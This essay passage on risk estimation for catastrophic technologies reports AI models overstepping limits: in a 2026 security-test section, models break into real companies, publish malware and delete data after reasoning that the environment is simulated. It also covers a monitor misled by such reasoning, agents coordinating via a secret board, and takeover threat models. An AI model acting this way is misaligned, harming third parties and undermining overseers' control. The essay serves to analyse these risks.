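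People normally expect to be asked before someone puts them at risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who comes to a rising drawbridge and asks the family in the back whether to try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver did ask them. Nobody asked the world's population about the Trinity test, and during the war nobody could have done so without revealing the project. Ord doubts that a single nation, let alone a handful of scientists, had the right to decide that the checking was thorough enough.

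Stopping the American project would not have removed the danger, because a German bomb could also have ignited the atmosphere. The German armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg never gave him a final answer about whether a chain reaction would stay under control. If the American calculation had shown that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, the safest course might have been to share it with the Germans.

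### When the safety argument is wrong

Bethe was certain, and later measurements proved him right. But Bostrom's warning that most of a tiny risk may lie in the chance that the study is wrong applies even to experts of his standing. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had already put the point into a formula. A safety study can only give the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. The full probability is

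P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed),

where the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a study estimates the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 per cent chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, which brings the total to about one in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the study's own figure, and making that figure smaller would hardly change the total. No human argument is anywhere near reliable enough to support a figure as small as 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a dangerous black hole.

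One chance in a thousand that the study is wrong is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers would be retracted if all journals received the same scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. A safety analysis for an earlier accelerator, at Brookhaven in New York State, took about thirty steps to conclude that the annual risk was below one in 500 million. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong.

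That analysis did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had never destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be around to notice if they had. The accelerator ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The most important number in the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. If the 1 per cent above were one in a million, the total would be back near one in a billion.

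The laboratory that had ruled out atmospheric ignition later made a more dramatic error. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The Los Alamos designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing, but it supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Ord notes that the designers had spent much longer on this calculation than their predecessors had on ignition, and knew more about fusion. He would want less than a 1 per cent chance of a major error in a calculation on which everyone's life depended, and he doubts that the wartime physicists could have promised that.

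Comparing the ignition calculation with the Castle Bravo test is a little unfair to Konopinski, Marvin and Teller. They exaggerated every danger they could think of, while the Bravo designers were making a best estimate. A threefold error would have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6, but it would not have made a bomb 100,000 times hotter. Bravo is more worrying because experts left out a reaction they thought didn't matter, and exaggerating the known reactions gives no protection against an omitted one. We also can't tell from one surprising test how often such errors occur. The designers survived this one, learned from it, and made lithium-7 the main ingredient of later bombs.

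The best protection is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster when both are flawed is 1 per cent, the second argument reduces the total risk from one in 100,000 to about one in 100 million. Bethe offered an argument of this sort in 1946. The elements in air and water are also common in stars, which are far hotter than the air around a bomb. If those elements reacted readily, stars would have used them up or shone much more brightly. He conceded that this was only supplementary evidence, because physicists' knowledge of the temperatures inside stars was partly theoretical.

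### A similar calculation for AI

Engels and colleagues, including Tegmark, want a comparable figure for AI. They propose the name "Compton constant" for the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. The Guardian reported in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) that Tegmark called on companies to calculate it before they release such systems, and that he put his own estimate at 90 per cent. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that it was not enough for the companies to say "we feel good about it".

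Their paper takes a first step towards such a calculation for scalable oversight, the idea that a weaker but trusted AI system could supervise a stronger one, which would then supervise one stronger still. The researchers had language models play four games in which one model tried to deceive or outwit another, for instance by hiding a fault in a computer program. They rated each model as an attacker and as an overseer, on the scale used for chess players. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger, a gap at which the better chess player wins about ten games in eleven. The estimates were between 9 and 14 per cent for three of the games and 52 per cent for the fourth, where an overseer guessing at random would have been right half the time. The rates generally fell as the gap widened.

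Failure rates of around 90 per cent resemble Tegmark's personal estimate, but the paper does not present them as the chance of losing control of a real system. The games were simple, and the attackers misbehaved because the researchers had told them to. The paper leaves a realistic estimate to future research. It also notes that experts disagree widely about the probability of losing control. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, considers it negligible, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has put it at 10 to 20 per cent, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, thinks it is high enough to make loss of control the default outcome. Bethe's colleagues, by contrast, accepted his answer quickly because they could check it.

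A single probability would not be enough, because companies keep building new systems. If each new generation has a probability *p* of causing permanent loss of control, the chance that humans are still in control after *n* generations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a new generation every six months and a risk of 1 per cent each time, that chance falls to one half after about 34 years. With a risk of 10 per cent, it falls to one half after a little over three years.

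The harder problem is the lack of a theory of AI systems comparable to the nuclear physics Konopinski used. He knew what would sustain the reaction and what would stop it, and he could set an uncertain quantity at its worst plausible value and check whether the air was still safe. Nobody knows the worst plausible value for how well a future AI system could deceive its overseers. Unlike nitrogen, a capable AI system might also notice a test and behave differently.

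Researchers can write equations, but these rest on assumptions that nobody has confirmed. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a race between AI capability and human oversight and derives some exact results. It uses the ratio between the two to measure whether oversight is adequate, a choice it calls "a modelling assumption, not a theorem about alignment". Even a good theory of scalable oversight might not describe what companies do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods on its working systems.

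One defence of rough numbers is that people who must make a decision have nothing better. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of danger before its last launch although they had no large statistical trials. Risk managers routinely use imprecise, contested expert estimates, and going ahead without an estimate is also a choice. That is a good reason to ask companies for their estimates and reasoning, but not to treat a low estimate as proof of safety, since the formula of Ord and colleagues applies to companies as well.

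The formula also lowers very high estimates. If Tegmark's argument for a 90 per cent risk has an even chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5 per cent if it is flawed, the total risk is 47.5 per cent. This is about half his figure but still far above any limit Compton could have had in mind. The practical dispute about AI is mostly over whether the risk is nearer to 50 per cent or to zero, and correcting for hidden errors cannot settle that.

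An optimist can reply that AI does not need such a calculation because developers can test it in small steps. They can build a slightly more capable model, try it in a restricted setting, and fix what goes wrong before building the next. The scientists at Trinity could not first test whether a small part of the atmosphere would ignite. Ord and colleagues recommend checking estimates of rare disasters against smaller, more common ones, and some small AI failures have already happened, as when models broke into real systems during tests in 2026. People survive small failures and can learn from them, so the first of Bostrom's four reasons does not apply as long as the failures stay small.

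Testing in steps works only if the results of each step help developers predict the next. Tests of a model too weak to escape its overseers cannot establish what a stronger one would do, and good behaviour is falsely reassuring if the model behaves well because it has detected the test. The nuclear physicists also worked in steps, from accelerator experiments to bombs thousands of times more powerful than Trinity. They could predict a fireball from collisions between single nuclei because they had a theory that covered both. AI developers can test a whole system directly, which the physicists could not safely do, but they have no comparable theory for predicting the level of capability at which their results will stop being a guide.

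## AI models that broke into real systems during tests in 2026

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of real organisations during security tests meant to involve only fictional ones. The break-ins did little damage. Optimists about step-by-step testing hope for small failures like these, and the companies did learn from them, although Anthropic had to revise its first explanation within six weeks.

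### What the models did

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how well it can hack. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, which human security experts also use for training. The tester sets up the computers of an invented company, hides a piece of secret information on one of them, and asks the model to break in and get it. The model runs without the public version's safeguards because the test is meant to measure what it can do without them.

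On 9 September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which its Claude models got into real systems during such exercises. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built all of the exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also did not limit where the models could look for the secret.

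In the case that worried Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. The software stayed there for less than an hour, but 15 real systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get into the company's database. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), reports that the model had written early on that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. The model then reasoned that the internet must be fake, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026.

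In four separate runs of the same exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four, it eventually wrote that the company was real and carried on. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data, downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application, worked out that the target was real and stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems when it could not abort its task. These runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and no person stepped in.

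Irregular's exercises went wrong for other developers too. Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access. ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) cites a press report that the model also changed the company's internal system. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that the fictional target again shared a real company's name. Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems were real. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the companies suffered no damage and that it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment.

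### Who noticed

Mitigation usually starts when someone notices the harm. PyPI's security software removed the malicious package automatically, but the victims seem to have noticed little. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had detected the break-in.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test. Anthropic began the search and stopped its security tests on 23 July, found three incidents the next day, and told the affected organisations on 27 July.

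The search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only in August, while collecting material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The break-in had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Google's incidents took longer to become public. Irregular says it notified the developers concerned in late July, but Google did not confirm the break-ins until mid-September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. Meta's confirmation also followed a press report. Laws such as California's SB 53 require large developers to report some serious incidents, but developers can't report incidents they haven't found.

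People outside these companies therefore depend on the companies' records and candour. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face attack, but Fortune (2026) reports that it limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. Even when investigators have wide access, the public may not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate inquiry into how far AI was speeding up the company's research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping competitors build AI faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers cannot check whether the missing evidence would have changed their minds.

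Outsiders found one case. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed that Mythos 5 had acted against real people during AISI's exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI (2026) concluded that the model had caused no real-world harm but called the incident serious. AISI could find the problem because it had run the tests and kept the transcripts, and few other outsiders are in that position.

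### An explanation that changed

Anthropic also used the transcripts to look for the cause, and in July it mainly blamed the set-up of the tests. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so they had "arguably reasonably" treated everything they met as part of a simulation. Its newest model had stopped when it found a real target, which Anthropic took as a cautiously hopeful sign. Google's view that Gemini's behaviour was not misalignment resembles Anthropic's first explanation.

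Anthropic withdrew much of it in September, after more careful experiments. Its researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw, to see whether it would act differently. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so a mistaken belief could not fully explain its attacks. It also became less reassuring that the research model had stopped, because it kept attacking in most of the repeated runs.

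Anthropic now describes two faults in the models, which are biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a readiness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company admitted that its claims about what a model believed, based on what the model wrote, were too strong.

The researchers could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning, but Anthropic now thinks that one of its training decisions was a mistake and probably made the model behave worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on impossible tasks and been rewarded for accepting failure instead of forcing its way through. Anthropic chose the version without these exercises because employees found it much more usable. It was also unsure of the exercises' quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The chosen version did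 slightly worse on safety tests, but the gap was no larger than the usual variation between training runs.

The correction was fairly quick. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes how the company paused its security tests and some of its training, and added software that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now keep exercises off the internet by default, check the connection before every test, and make sure the task can be solved. They must also tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the model turns out to have access. Irregular says it has fixed the known problems on its side.

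Newer models also behaved better when Anthropic recreated the conditions. In an exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, against roughly 30 per cent for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's replica of the PyPI case, the newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to tell how they would behave on the real internet.

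These incidents come closer to meeting the five conditions than the chatbot deaths do. Everyone who needed to respond was still around to do so, and the losses were small enough to repair. The harm came to light mostly because developers searched their own files, so detection was the weak point. The lessons have already changed the next round of tests, but those tests still involve models that people can switch off.

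### The first system that could win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that such lessons will last. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers can study their mistakes and retrain a system only until one becomes able to overpower humanity. After that, a system that turned against people would succeed, and nobody could correct it. Developers must therefore find their methods by working on weaker systems, and those methods must work the first time they are used on a system that could overpower humanity.

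Yudkowsky and Soares expect the two kinds of system to differ in ways that might make a first attempt fail. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks, may understand its own situation better, and may behave well only until it no longer has to. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but cannot repair after launch. Engineers have lost probes this way despite understanding the physics, and AI developers understand their systems far less well.

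This argument holds even if AI improves smoothly, because some system must still be the first that could win, and developers may not know which one it is. Tests on weaker systems may still be useful, depending on how much of the knowledge carries over to that first system.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, thinks a lot of it will. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is a response to an earlier version of the argument. He agreed that developers have to get the first critical attempt right, but denied that this stops them from learning through earlier experiments and failures. He said they could reproduce many of the problems in weaker systems and use normal research methods to find out what works. OpenAI's position in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) is similar, and treats human-level AI as one step in a series.

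Gradual progress may also help. If each model is only slightly better than the last, the first one able to overpower humanity as it was in 2026 will face people helped by models almost as good, and its developers may have time to notice trouble. This argument depends on those other models being trustworthy and on the gap staying small.

The 2026 incidents give each side some support. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier tests, where Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices in a business exercise and an earlier Mythos model searched for users' login details without permission. But Anthropic's pre-release checks did not show that these faults could be so severe. A developer could have known that Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned dishonestly without expecting it to attack real organisations for hours. If a model could do irreversible harm, underestimating the severity of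 its faults would be the critical mistake.

Anthropic later tested whether a monitoring system that reviews transcripts after the fact would have caught the incidents. The system, which relies on another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50 per cent. A supervising model can evidently miss the same things as the model it supervises. Anthropic's newer software for blocking break-outs caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built it after learning what to look for. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

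Learning in steps also takes time. Anthropic had tried to improve its monitoring with every generation of models, much as Christiano's view would recommend. But by the spring of 2026, it was creating new training exercises faster than it could check them. It froze all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the exercises. A company under more pressure from competitors might not have stopped, and its next model would then have arrived before anyone understood the previous one.

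Yudkowsky and Soares most fear an AI that conceals its aims until it can win. None of Anthropic's four incidents tests that danger. Each involved a single model that stuck to its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything. Such failures leave a full record, but an AI that concealed its aims would leave a misleading one, and experience with reckless models might even make its overseers too confident.

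OpenAI's Hugging Face incident came somewhat closer, because several agents used a secret message board to work together on the attack. One of the outside investigators called it "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Anthropic also describes the summer's incidents as warning shots, though their small scale makes them easy to dismiss as mistakes in a test.

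### Small errors and larger ones

If small failures are so instructive, preventing them deprives people of chances to learn. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this case about technology in general in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He opposed the rule that nobody may try anything until they can show that it will do no harm, which he called "trial without error". He argued that nobody can foresee every effect of a new technology, so the rule keeps people from learning through experience what is dangerous and how to cope with it. It also blocks inventions that would have made people safer. Wildavsky preferred to accept small dangers to avoid or reduce large ones.

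Security tests are trials in this sense, and Anthropic's new rules illustrate the drawback he had in mind. An exercise with no internet connection cannot harm an outside company, but it is less realistic. Anthropic acknowledged in July that developers have to weigh realism against danger. A developer that never allowed realistic tests would have fewer accidents but know less about its model at release.

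Wildavsky knew the philosopher Robert Goodin's objection, made about nuclear power, that trial and error is suitable only when people have good reason to expect the errors to be small. Wildavsky thought that many small trials were the best way to keep errors small. His argument is persuasive for drugs or machines, where an unexpected side effect harms some people and warns the rest, but it doesn't justify a trial whose failure could kill everyone. For trials between these extremes, it supports testing AI models early, while they are weak, and in places where the damage will stay limited.

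The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne reach a more disturbing conclusion in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024). They imagine a climber who is certain to fall eventually. Equipment that lets the climber get higher first makes the fall worse. Their argument about AI has three assumptions:

1. AI systems will fail at some point.
2. A more powerful system does more harm when it fails.
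3. Safety measures allow systems to become more powerful before they fail.

If all three are true, safety work can increase the expected harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that a failure of the first generation of AI kills ten people, and that a failure of each later generation is ten times worse. A failure of the ninth generation kills a billion people, and a failure of the tenth could kill everyone. The table gives the chance of a failure in the tenth generation or later, for three levels of reliability. In the first two columns of results, a failure in any generation permanently ends AI development, while in the last, people continue developing AI after every failure they survive.

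| Chance that each generation fails | Stop only after a failure | Stop after a failure or 20 generations | Carry on after small failures, stop after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 39% | 27% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 1% | 1% |

If people stop only after a failure, better safety makes disaster more likely, because unreliable systems almost always fail while they are weak, while reliable ones almost always survive long enough to become deadly. If people stop after 20 generations, only mediocre safety increases the danger. Cutting the failure rate from 50 to 10 per cent raises the danger from 0.2 to 27 per cent, but cutting it to 0.1 per cent lowers the danger to about 1 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on whether failure is inevitable, and someone who thinks that developers could become very reliable, or could stop in time, can reject the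 first assumption.

The other two assumptions are also open to doubt. A powerful system need not do more harm if safety measures limit the damage when it fails, as a sealed test environment does. And some safety measures, such as pausing training or refusing to release a model, keep systems weaker. Cappelen and his co-authors consider several replies to their argument and find difficulties with each, partly because fallible people design the safety measures. That is a good reason not to expect perfect safety measures, but the table shows that a failure rate well above zero can still be low enough to make the climb much safer.

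The argument also works only if the small failure happens instead of the large one. If people carry on as before, an early accident only adds to the harm, and better safety always helps, as the last column shows. An accident could still be worth having if it taught developers enough to make later generations more reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect little of that knowledge to still apply to a system that could win, while Christiano expects much more of it to. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic resumed its security tests and most of the training it had paused, with stricter rules, and later released more capable models.

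## Liability and insurance for nuclear accidents and for AI

In the 1950s, the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, but neither the companies nor their insurers would bear the full cost of the worst possible accident. They would go ahead only with government backing (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*), which Congress provided in 1957 through the Price-Anderson Act. Some legal scholars now treat the act as a model for AI because it makes a whole industry pay for an accident that could bankrupt a single company. But it also limits what the industry pays, and an AI catastrophe could cost hundreds of times more than that limit.

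### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for an accident

The owner of each American reactor site must currently buy $500 million of private liability insurance, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the reactors. This insurance costs an average of $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. Under the Act, which OpenJurist reproduces, owners who have to carry as much cover as private insurers will sell must also join a second scheme.

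That scheme pays once claims pass $500 million. The owners of all large reactors then split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, regardless of whose reactor failed. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this as the industry insuring itself. The owners pay nothing into it until an accident happens. With 95 reactors taking part, it can raise about $15 billion. If a court finds that even this may fall short, each owner owes up to 5 per cent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor. The total, in billions of dollars, is

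0.5 + (95 × 0.158) + (95 × 0.0079) ≈ 16.3.

The companies owe the public nothing beyond that amount. According to U.S. *Senate Report 109-99*, Congress has promised to "thoroughly review" any larger accident and take whatever action it finds necessary, but it has not promised to pay a particular sum. If an accident did $100 billion of damage to the public, taxpayers or the victims would bear about $84 billion of it.

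The system has worked well for smaller accidents. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Insurers already had money available and gave evacuated families cash for living expenses, asking them to return what they did not spend. They also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, roughly half of the private cover then available, although the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

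The Act does less to prevent accidents. If a reactor caused $15 billion of damage, its owner would pay the same share per reactor as an owner whose reactors had run perfectly. The risk of losing an expensive reactor gives owners a good reason to be careful, but the liability itself adds little incentive.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, notes that the plant at Three Mile Island had liability insurance when it failed. The accident frightened the owners of other plants because a single careless company could turn the public against all of them. They founded an institute that inspects and grades plants, and a mutual insurer, which its customers own. The mutual insures only members of the institute and uses the inspections to set its premiums. The law had made the owners liable for each other's accidents since 1975, but they started policing one another only after a serious one.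 The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to take away a licence helped to make them comply.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people "judgment-proof" when they own too little to pay what a court orders. In the 1980s, the economist Steven Shavell concluded that such people will take too little care to avoid a harm that costs more than they own, because they cannot lose more than that. A company's shareholders are in this position, because they can lose their investment but do not have to pay the rest of the company's debts.

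Suppose a precaution lowers the probability of an accident by Δ*p*, and the accident would do harm *H*. The precaution is worth Δ*p* × *H* to society. A company whose assets *A* are smaller than *H* gains only Δ*p* × *A*. It will refuse any precaution that costs more than this, even if society would gain far more than the cost.

A hypothetical AI developer worth $500 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and could halve that chance by spending $20 billion.

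| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $10 trillion | $500 billion |
| Expected loss at 1% | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected loss at 0.5% | $50 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Benefit of the precaution | $50 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Benefit minus the $20 billion cost | +$30 billion | −$17.5 billion |

The precaution is worth far more to society than it costs, but it is a very poor investment for the developer, which would have to be worth $4 trillion to break even.

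The economist T. Randolph Beard found that a company that might go bankrupt has less to lose after spending money on safety, so each dollar of safety costs it slightly less than a dollar. The discount is tiny for rare disasters. After spending $20 billion on safety, the developer has $20 billion less to lose in a catastrophe that now has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening, which saves it an expected $100 million.

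Trout reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that companies do behave this way, but he doubts that this is the main problem with AI companies. He considers whether they could pay a bill of $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Based on their 2025 finances, many of the start-ups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. He also doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

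This conclusion depends on the size of the damage. No AI company could pay for $10 trillion of damage. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the entire insurance industry may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Insurance did not fully cover even the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

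Trout's other reasons why AI companies might neglect rare catastrophes are more convincing. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, and a company that fixes the problem can win business from its rivals. But the victims of a catastrophe would mostly be people who had never bought the product and so could not punish the company by leaving. Safety research is also expensive, and competitors can copy the results. Finally, Trout expects the developer that most underestimates the danger to be the most willing to build a powerful system quickly. Companies correct that mistake quickly when accidents are common, but not when they are very rare.

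### When nobody is left to sue

If an AI caused human extinction, no one would be left to sue the developer or hear the case. The developer's expected liability for extinction would therefore be zero, and only its own interest in surviving would deter it.

Extinction would cost the owners their $500 billion company just as bankruptcy would, so halving a 1 per cent chance of extinction is worth $2.5 billion to them. They and their employees would also die. If 5,000 people work for the developer and each values their own life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, halving the chance is worth another $250 million. At the same rate, it would be worth $400 trillion to the eight billion people alive, which is several times what the world economy produces in a year. Nobody could collect such a sum, but it indicates how much of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

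The calculation understates executives' concern for others, since they have families and many of them care about strangers. It also understates the pressure of competition. A developer that expects a rival to build the same dangerous system gains little safety by holding back, and may believe that the world would be better off if it built the system first. Trout points out that the industry's leaders describe the race in these terms.

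Good intentions do not remove the danger either. Bostrom and two colleagues named one version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten developers each examine a deadly system. They are well-meaning and have as much reason to want to survive as anyone else, but each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the system safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

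### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts make AI companies pay for uninsurable risks while the companies still exist to pay. An uninsurable risk is a risk of harm so great that nobody could pay for it. When an AI system causes limited harm in a way that reveals such a risk, the court would award the victims the usual compensation, plus punitive damages for the disaster that could have happened.

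To give the developer the right incentive, the punitive damages would have to be

*D* = P(catastrophe) × *H* / P(small accident).

Suppose the developer in the example also has a 50 per cent chance of a small accident that would reveal the danger. The damages would then be 0.01 × $10 trillion / 0.5 = $200 billion, which the developer could pay. Its expected bill would be $100 billion, the same as society's expected loss. If the $20 billion precaution halved the chances of both the small accident and the catastrophe, it would save an expected $50 billion in damages, so a purely selfish developer would now buy it.

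The scheme works only if small accidents are fairly common. If the chance of one were only 5 per cent, the damages would have to be $2 trillion, but the developer could pay no more than its $500 billion. Halving the chance of a small accident would then save the developer $12.5 billion, which is again less than the precaution would cost. If catastrophe came without a smaller accident first, for instance because an AI system concealed its aims until it could win, no case would reach court.

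The 2026 break-ins, which did little damage, are the sort of event Weil had in mind. To set punitive damages for one of them, a jury would have to decide how likely the same fault was to cause a global disaster. Yann LeCun would presumably put the chance near zero and Max Tegmark far higher, so the award could range from almost nothing to more than the company is worth.

Large awards would also make companies less willing to look for their own accidents. Anthropic discovered its first three break-ins only because it searched its own files. If each discovery could have cost it billions of dollars, its lawyers might well have advised against the search. Lawmakers could reduce the damages for companies that report themselves, but a discount large enough to persuade companies to report might also weaken the deterrent.

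American law would have to change too. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a small accident did $100 million of damage, an award of $200 billion would be 2,000 times the compensation. Weil's supporters could cite cases in which the Court took into account harm that could have happened, but it has never done so on anything like this scale.

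### Insurance as a regulator

Compulsory insurance can reward safety before any accident happens, because an insurer charges for the risk in advance and can lower the price if it sees that a company has become safer. In theory, a policy covering the full $10 trillion would cost the developer at least $100 billion a year at a 1 per cent annual risk. Halving the risk would save $50 billion a year, so the developer would be willing to pay for the precaution.

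Nobody could sell that policy, because all American property and casualty insurers together have only about $1.1 trillion of capital to spare for losses, according to Trout. A policy of $20 billion, his upper limit, would cost about $200 million a year at the same risk, before the insurer's expenses and profit. Halving the risk would save the developer $100 million a year, which is tiny compared with a precaution that costs $20 billion. The price of insurance alone would therefore hardly affect the developer's decision.

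Besides setting a price, insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it until it takes certain precautions, require it to pay the first part of any loss, and fund safety research. American car insurers tested how well cars protected people in crashes long before the federal regulator did. But insurance also creates moral hazard, the temptation to be less careful when someone else will pay. Whether insurance reduces harm overall depends on which effect is stronger.

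Trout finds that insurers work hardest to prevent losses when they cover a few large clients against enormous claims, because they cannot wait for several disasters to provide statistics. Specialised insurers do this better than general ones, and mutuals do it especially well. The law also has to make clear who is liable, preferably without requiring proof of carelessness. Otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to help its client avoid blame than avoid accidents. He cites research on insurance against hacking, where insurers have hired lawyers who hid damaging information about what went wrong.

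He recommends a law requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes but not everyday harms, which the market already covers. Ideally, a single mutual owned by the major developers would provide this insurance. The law would forbid a company to meet the requirement through an insurer that it owned and that covered only itself. The arrangement would resemble the one nuclear operators built after Three Mile Island, but the developers would have it before their first disaster. He works for an AI insurer but reports that it did not fund the research.

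In December 2025, Trout gave an example of the accidents he wanted to cover: a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other computers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Milder versions had happened by the following summer. An insurer with $20 billion at stake would probably have checked whether the test computers really had no internet connection. Finding that fault required no theory of AI, only the kind of routine check that insurers are good at insisting on. They are less likely to find dangers that nobody has thought of. Trout concedes this, but doubts that any other institution does better. Insurance would also do little about deliberate misuse, since people cannot insure themselves against the consequences of harm they intend to cause.

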